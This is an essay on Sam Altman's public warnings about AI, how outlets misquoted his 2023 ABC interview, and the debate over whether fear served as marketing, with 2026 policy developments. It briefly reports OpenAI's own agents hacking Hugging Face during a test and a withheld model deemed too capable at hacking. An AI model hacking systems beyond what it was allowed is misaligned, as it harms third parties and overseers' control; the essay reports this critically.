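The American government then moved towards approval in practice. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it was too good at hacking for general release. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners so they could strengthen their defences before others had similar models. Altman had contrasted public release with secrecy and left out this option. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models* called the Trump administration's response to Mythos a "180", from dismissing safety concerns to suppressing a model's release.

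The new policy soon affected OpenAI, which initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a lack of transparency in how officials evaluated and approved such models. OpenAI was therefore subject to something close to the prior approval Altman had called disastrous, without the published standards a licensing law might have provided.

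OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its own agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman considered the hack the company's biggest wake-up call. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI backed a California law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report any loss of control over a model. The company also asked the state to add monitoring of models during development, which would give government some of the insight Altman had asked for on ABC.

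The hack fits Alexander's idea that a limited accident could prompt a useful response. It also exposed a weakness in the case for gradual release, because Altman had treated release as the point when a model's mistakes begin to matter, and these agents did their damage during a test.

In September he told Allen that he expected progress on "alignment and safety" to set OpenAI's pace from then on, which meant slowing releases so that controls could catch up. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that people can monitor and control the model.

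Slower releases can bring back the problem he described to Jarvis. If OpenAI holds back its models but keeps building better ones, the gap between what it has and what the public has seen grows. By that September, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Altman told Allen that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. Slowing training as well would keep the gap from growing, so his condition about training matters more than the one about release.

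In October he told a Politico podcast that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people's freedom to use it. He had argued as early as June 2023 that the benefits outweighed the costs, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is 'most important step yet'* (2023). But with Jarvis he had mainly defended release as a way to prevent worse harm later. Now he was defending it even where harm was certain, so long as the risks were "bounded" and not catastrophic. He included major hacks among the harms he would accept, although a hack had led OpenAI to stop training that summer. Presumably he would treat a criminal using a model differently from a model that escapes its developers, but the two cases are not always easy to distinguish.

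Revell's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (2026) presented these remarks as a rejection of Anthropic's call for slower development. But Altman had publicly supported that call when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it in September. Altman and Amodei disagreed about access and regulation. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥特曼* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, Altman rejected the view that a single San Francisco laboratory should hold the technology, prevent every harm and distribute the benefits, and contrasted it with OpenAI's preference for light regulation. Amodei's published proposal, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, was instead for a regulator like the one for American aviation, with the power to require tests and audits and to block a release. Altman himself had recommended something similar to the Senate in 2023.

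The agreement both companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is weaker because its standards are voluntary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. By then, Congress had still not passed a law on AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

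## How the remarks were quoted and disputed

Other outlets began publishing stories based on ABC's interview the day after it aired. Many of them seem to have worked from ABC's written article, because they quote Altman as saying "careful", as the article does, while BYU's transcript has "cautious". The article includes his remark that "we" were scared but omits his admission that he was scared himself, so reporters who relied on it would have missed the admission.

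### Who was scared, and of what

WSB Radio paraphrased Altman briefly and fairly, reporting his view that his company "has a healthy fear" of AI. The wording keeps the fear mild and attributes it to OpenAI.

*Tech guru behind ChatGPT 'a little bit scared' of his creation* (Clark, 2023), published by Fox News on 17 March, changed Altman's "we" to "he" and "this" to "his creation". The video supports the first change, since Altman told Jarvis that he was a little bit scared himself. The second is doubtful because Altman had been talking about AI more broadly, whereas a photo caption in the Fox story names ChatGPT as the creation he feared. A CNBC story of 20 March, carried by NBC Boston, came closer by saying he was scared of "artificial intelligence technology" and its possible effects on work, elections and disinformation. It also put "authoritarian regimes" in quotation marks, though in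 the video Altman says "authoritarian governments".

Altman said that the public should be happy because OpenAI was scared, offering his company's nervousness as a reassurance. The Washington Examiner's *Good for public to be ‘little scared’ of ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO says* reversed this in its opening, which reports that he was happy because the public was hesitant, though it quotes him correctly two paragraphs later. That opening has him recommending fear to the public, which is close to what his critics would soon accuse him of doing.

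Two foreign sites left out the words "a little bit" when quoting Altman's remark about being scared. iGuRu's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the English version of a Greek story, quotes him as saying that people should be happy "that we're scared". ForkLog's *Sam Altman Acknowledges Risks of ChatGPT* omits the same words, although its bracketed explanation that he feared "the potential of AI" is closer to his probable meaning than Fox's headline. ForkLog publishes in both Russian and English, and its quotations read as though someone had translated them into Russian and back, with "co-pilot" becoming "second pilot", for example.

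Other changes in ForkLog's version distorted Altman's meaning more. He had warned that society had "a limited amount of time" to respond to developers with weaker safety limits. ForkLog wrote that society "still has some time", which sounds reassuring. It also changed his worry that jobs could change within "a single-digit number of years" to one about "a definite number of years", removing the only time limit he had attached to any of his warnings.

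### The quotation about jobs

Fox's headline also quoted Altman as saying that AI was "going to eliminate a lot of current jobs", implying that this was what scared him. Clark's story links Altman's answer about trust to the jobs quotation with "He continued", though about thirteen minutes separate the two in the long video. Just before the jobs remark, Jarvis had listed lost jobs, racial bias, misinformation and machines smarter than all of humanity, and asked why on earth he had created this technology. Altman answered that AI could "do the opposite of all of those things too", conceded that many current jobs would go, and added that "we can make much better ones."

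Clark printed that last sentence but left out the question and the start of the answer. Within the same quotation marks, he followed it with Altman's praise of AI as the greatest technology yet, which comes seven minutes earlier in the video.

The headline presented jobs as the explanation for a remark Altman had made about something wider, though ABC may share the blame. Clark quotes several phrases that the long video lacks, including "The reason to develop AI at all", so he was probably watching a different cut, in which the remark and Altman's comments on jobs may have been closer together. Jobs did trouble Altman, who told Jarvis that the speed at which they might change was the part he worried about most.

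The Blaze's *CEO behind ChatGPT admits he's 'a little bit scared'* used almost the same headline, but it kept Altman's claim that AI could do the opposite. It made a different error, saying that he kept in touch with officials in Washington so that America would win "the AI arms race". In the video, he says only that he is in regular contact with them. ABC's article mentions this contact in a passage about involving regulators and society to prevent harm.

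### Fortune's choice, and the wrong dates

Fortune left out the line about fear. Its 18 March article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers* (Mollman, 2023), led with the warning that other people would not adopt "some of the safety limits" that OpenAI used. The headline dropped "some of", so the others appeared to have no limits. Mollman also put the warning next to remarks about competition by OpenAI's chief scientist, which made it look like a criticism of business rivals. Altman did not say whom he meant. In the video, he had just been discussing whether ChatGPT would tell someone how to build a bomb.

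Mollman wrote that, for someone whose company sells AI, Altman was "notably forthcoming" about its dangers. Less than two weeks later, a columnist treated the same fact as a reason for suspicion.

The outlets also disagreed about the date. Altman and Jarvis spoke on Wednesday 15 March, and ABC broadcast the interview on Thursday. The Blaze reported the broadcast date correctly, but Fox gave Thursday as the day of the interview itself, and the Washington Examiner gave Sunday. ABC dated its own video pages Friday 17 March.

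The most serious misattribution came in June, when Shin wrote in Fortune that Altman had said the "careful" and "scared" sentences to senators at a committee hearing. He had said them in the television interview. Shin put the quotation under the heading "Frankenstein's monster?", making explicit the comparison that "his creation" had only implied. Her headline described the article's 15 quotes as charting Altman's "descent into sleepless panic", but they are not in chronological order. The first, about "lights out" for humanity, predates the ABC interview.

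### Fear as a sales pitch

By the end of March, the dispute had turned to Altman's motives. In the Los Angeles Times on 31 March, Brian Merchant argued that Altman kept telling the public how worried he was about his own product because this helped to sell it. Scaring customers is bad for most businesses, but OpenAI was selling the power of its technology, so warning that it was dangerously powerful also told customers that it worked.

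Merchant thought that calling the technology scary helped OpenAI sell it, both by making people want to try it and by making companies afraid of falling behind without it. He considered the second effect more important because he expected OpenAI to rely more on deals with large firms than on individual subscriptions. He cited the historian David Noble, who had found that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s. Managers bought the machines because they expected their competitors to, whether or not the machines proved useful.

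OpenAI's research could have the same effect. That month the company and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published a working paper estimating that language models could affect at least half of the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs. Merchant quoted Dan Greene, an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, who compared the exercise to having a new tool "tell its own fortune" and thought the forecast might help bring about what it predicted.

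The argument about corporate buyers is the stronger half of Merchant's case. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users before the interview, so Altman's remark cannot explain why people first tried it. The interview is also a weak example of what Merchant called "apocalyptic doomsaying". Merchant complained that talk of all-powerful machines drew attention away from more immediate harms, including misinformation, but Altman named disinformation first when asked about the worst outcome and treated a machine takeover as something from films.

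Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, shared Merchant's suspicion but put the opposing case to him in a podcast that April. Hendrix said OpenAI had perhaps been more open than any other startup about the possible harms of its technology. It had published or co-written papers on subjects including disinformation and the effects on labour, and its leaders had publicly explained the dangers. Social media executives had taken about two decades and many congressional subpoenas to do the same. "Isn't this what we want tech firms to do?" he asked.

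Merchant agreed that OpenAI should get some credit, but asked, "why the change now?" He said the company was making its most alarming claims, and keeping more of its work secret, just when it stood to earn the most money. He saw a feedback loop in which each dire statement brought more news coverage. He was unsure how deliberate this was, and he did not doubt that many AI founders were true believers. He thought they might be reckless rather than malicious, because the prospect of a fortune distorts people's judgment.

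The timing of Altman's warnings suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. A more capable model is worth more money and can also do more harm, so an honest executive and a cynical one would both have had more reason to give warnings in March 2023 than a year earlier. OpenAI's secrecy is harder to excuse. If the company gets credit for disclosing dangers, it should lose some for withholding the details outsiders need to check them.

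Altman had already answered the cruder criticism that his admission of fear discredited him. In his conversation with Lex Fridman, published on 25 March, he said he found it weird when people treated the admission as "a big dunk", meaning an easy point scored against him. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid" and that he empathises with people who are "a lot afraid". This is a good reply to that criticism, but it doesn't answer Merchant, whose later column argued that the admission was useful to OpenAI whether or not it was true.

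### Telling sincerity from marketing

Altman could have been frightened and also have known that saying so was good for business, so evidence for one motive is not evidence against the other. Outsiders can try to find out whether fear ever led him to say or do something that marketing would not have.

The most direct evidence would be what OpenAI's leaders said to one another. Merchant wanted an investigative reporter to find out whether anyone inside the company was uneasy about its public message, or when that message became strategic. Altman's earlier public statements are less helpful. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023) shows that he used similar language in February, so he did not invent it for Jarvis, but ChatGPT was already on the market by then.

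Merchant's theory explains some of Altman's warnings much better than others. Altman said on ABC that the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, which also advertises its skill at writing code. But he also said that it confidently makes things up, a defect that a salesman has less reason to mention, and told Jarvis that hallucination was the problem he tried to caution people about most.

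Conduct is harder to fake than speech, especially when it requires a sacrifice. Altman told Fridman that competitors would "take shortcuts we're not going to take", and in September 2026 he told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Outsiders can hold him to both statements. The two-week halt in training after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer is modest evidence in his favour, since OpenAI also had its reputation to protect. A long delay to a profitable model, with no scandal to force it, would be much better evidence.

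Outsiders also have trouble judging these warnings because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes, AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future ones months in advance. A warning that sounds like hype may therefore be about something real that nobody else can yet examine. Once the models come out, people can check whether the warning was accurate, though even an accurate warning can be meant to sell a product.

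### When fear became a liability

By 2026, many others had made arguments like Merchant's. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discussed the launch of GPT-4 and a frightening story about the model in OpenAI's system card, a document on the model's training and failures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have since repeated such accounts. According to the article, OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped bring about the events in the story. The article calls the result "the best advertising money can't buy". This is better evidence for Merchant's argument than Altman's tone of voice, because readers can compare what happened with what OpenAI published. However, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also included the less frightening finding that early versions were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

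Some critics thought these warnings were meant to influence governments more than customers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argued that AI companies fill the debate with possible future dangers, whereas older industries spread doubt about present ones. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly argued that talk of danger helps keep regulators away. The ABC interview only partly fits this theory. Altman asked for the government's attention and mostly described near-term harms, but his company had also been lobbying for lighter duties under European law.

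The computer scientist Cal Newport made the complaint with an analogy in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The comparison shows how odd it is to warn of a danger while continuing to build it, and Altman's remark about people with weaker safety limits has some of the same logic. But some buyers value a model because it can break into computers, and a burning truck is no use to anyone, so Ford would gain nothing from its announcement. Merchant's point was that OpenAI might gain from such a warning.

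Others thought fear had stopped helping to sell AI. In *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins*, Maney (2026), a consultant on how companies create new markets, responded to Altman's complaint that AI was spreading through the economy more slowly than he had expected. Maney wrote in Fortune that AI executives had only themselves to blame, because they had oversold the technology while threatening people's livelihoods, and the public had recoiled. He offered historical parallels, including the backlash against nuclear power in the 1980s, but no figures on lost sales. Even if he was right, fear could have won over managers in 2023 and alienated their employees later.

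OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. In April, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said AI companies needed to do "a much better job" of talking about the technology. Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that Lehane asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while they were facing personal attacks.

Altman took up the theme in August on a podcast hosted by David Senra. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* said in its headline that he regretted making the technology seem "scary", but the remarks it quotes are about other people. Altman complained that "a lot of the people building AI" had been saying it had a 25 percent chance of destroying the world while racing ahead anyway, and he said the field had explained itself badly. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has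 Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) notes that he named no company, though many took him to mean Anthropic. He wanted developers to promise people "more power and personal freedom" instead.

The headline was wrong about what Altman said, but there was some truth in it. Altman, who spoke of "lights-out for all of us" in January 2023, had helped make AI sound frightening, and he did not exempt himself when he criticised the field. His change of message also fits Merchant's theory, because he objected to scary talk after it had begun to erode support for the industry.

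"Wrong" referred to how quickly Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software business. He said he had underestimated the economy's inertia. If he remembers his expectations accurately, he was sincere when he told Jarvis he worried about fast-moving change.

He was soon issuing warnings again. In early September he told Allen that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "no one intellectually honest" could look at what was happening and not feel its weight. He had made much the same argument to Jarvis about his own fear. As in 2023, the warning also served to introduce a new product, OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, which he previewed in the same interview.

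Two weeks later, at a Salesforce conference, Altman said that "the world is right to be afraid of this", referring to the prospect that a few AI companies "could get too much power" over the economy and over what people believe. Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, includes the preceding sentence, which explains what "this" means. Without it, the remark sounds like a stronger version of the one from 2023. Altman separately named "a loss of control accident" as the other big challenge. That first warning is a poor advertisement for OpenAI, which is itself an AI company, although it could still hurt a rival that wants to keep its best models to itself.

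Headlines continued to exaggerate Altman's remarks. In October, Tangermann (2026) published *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, a story about Altman's remark to Politico on accepting "some bad things happening". According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026), Altman was answering a question about how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on safety.
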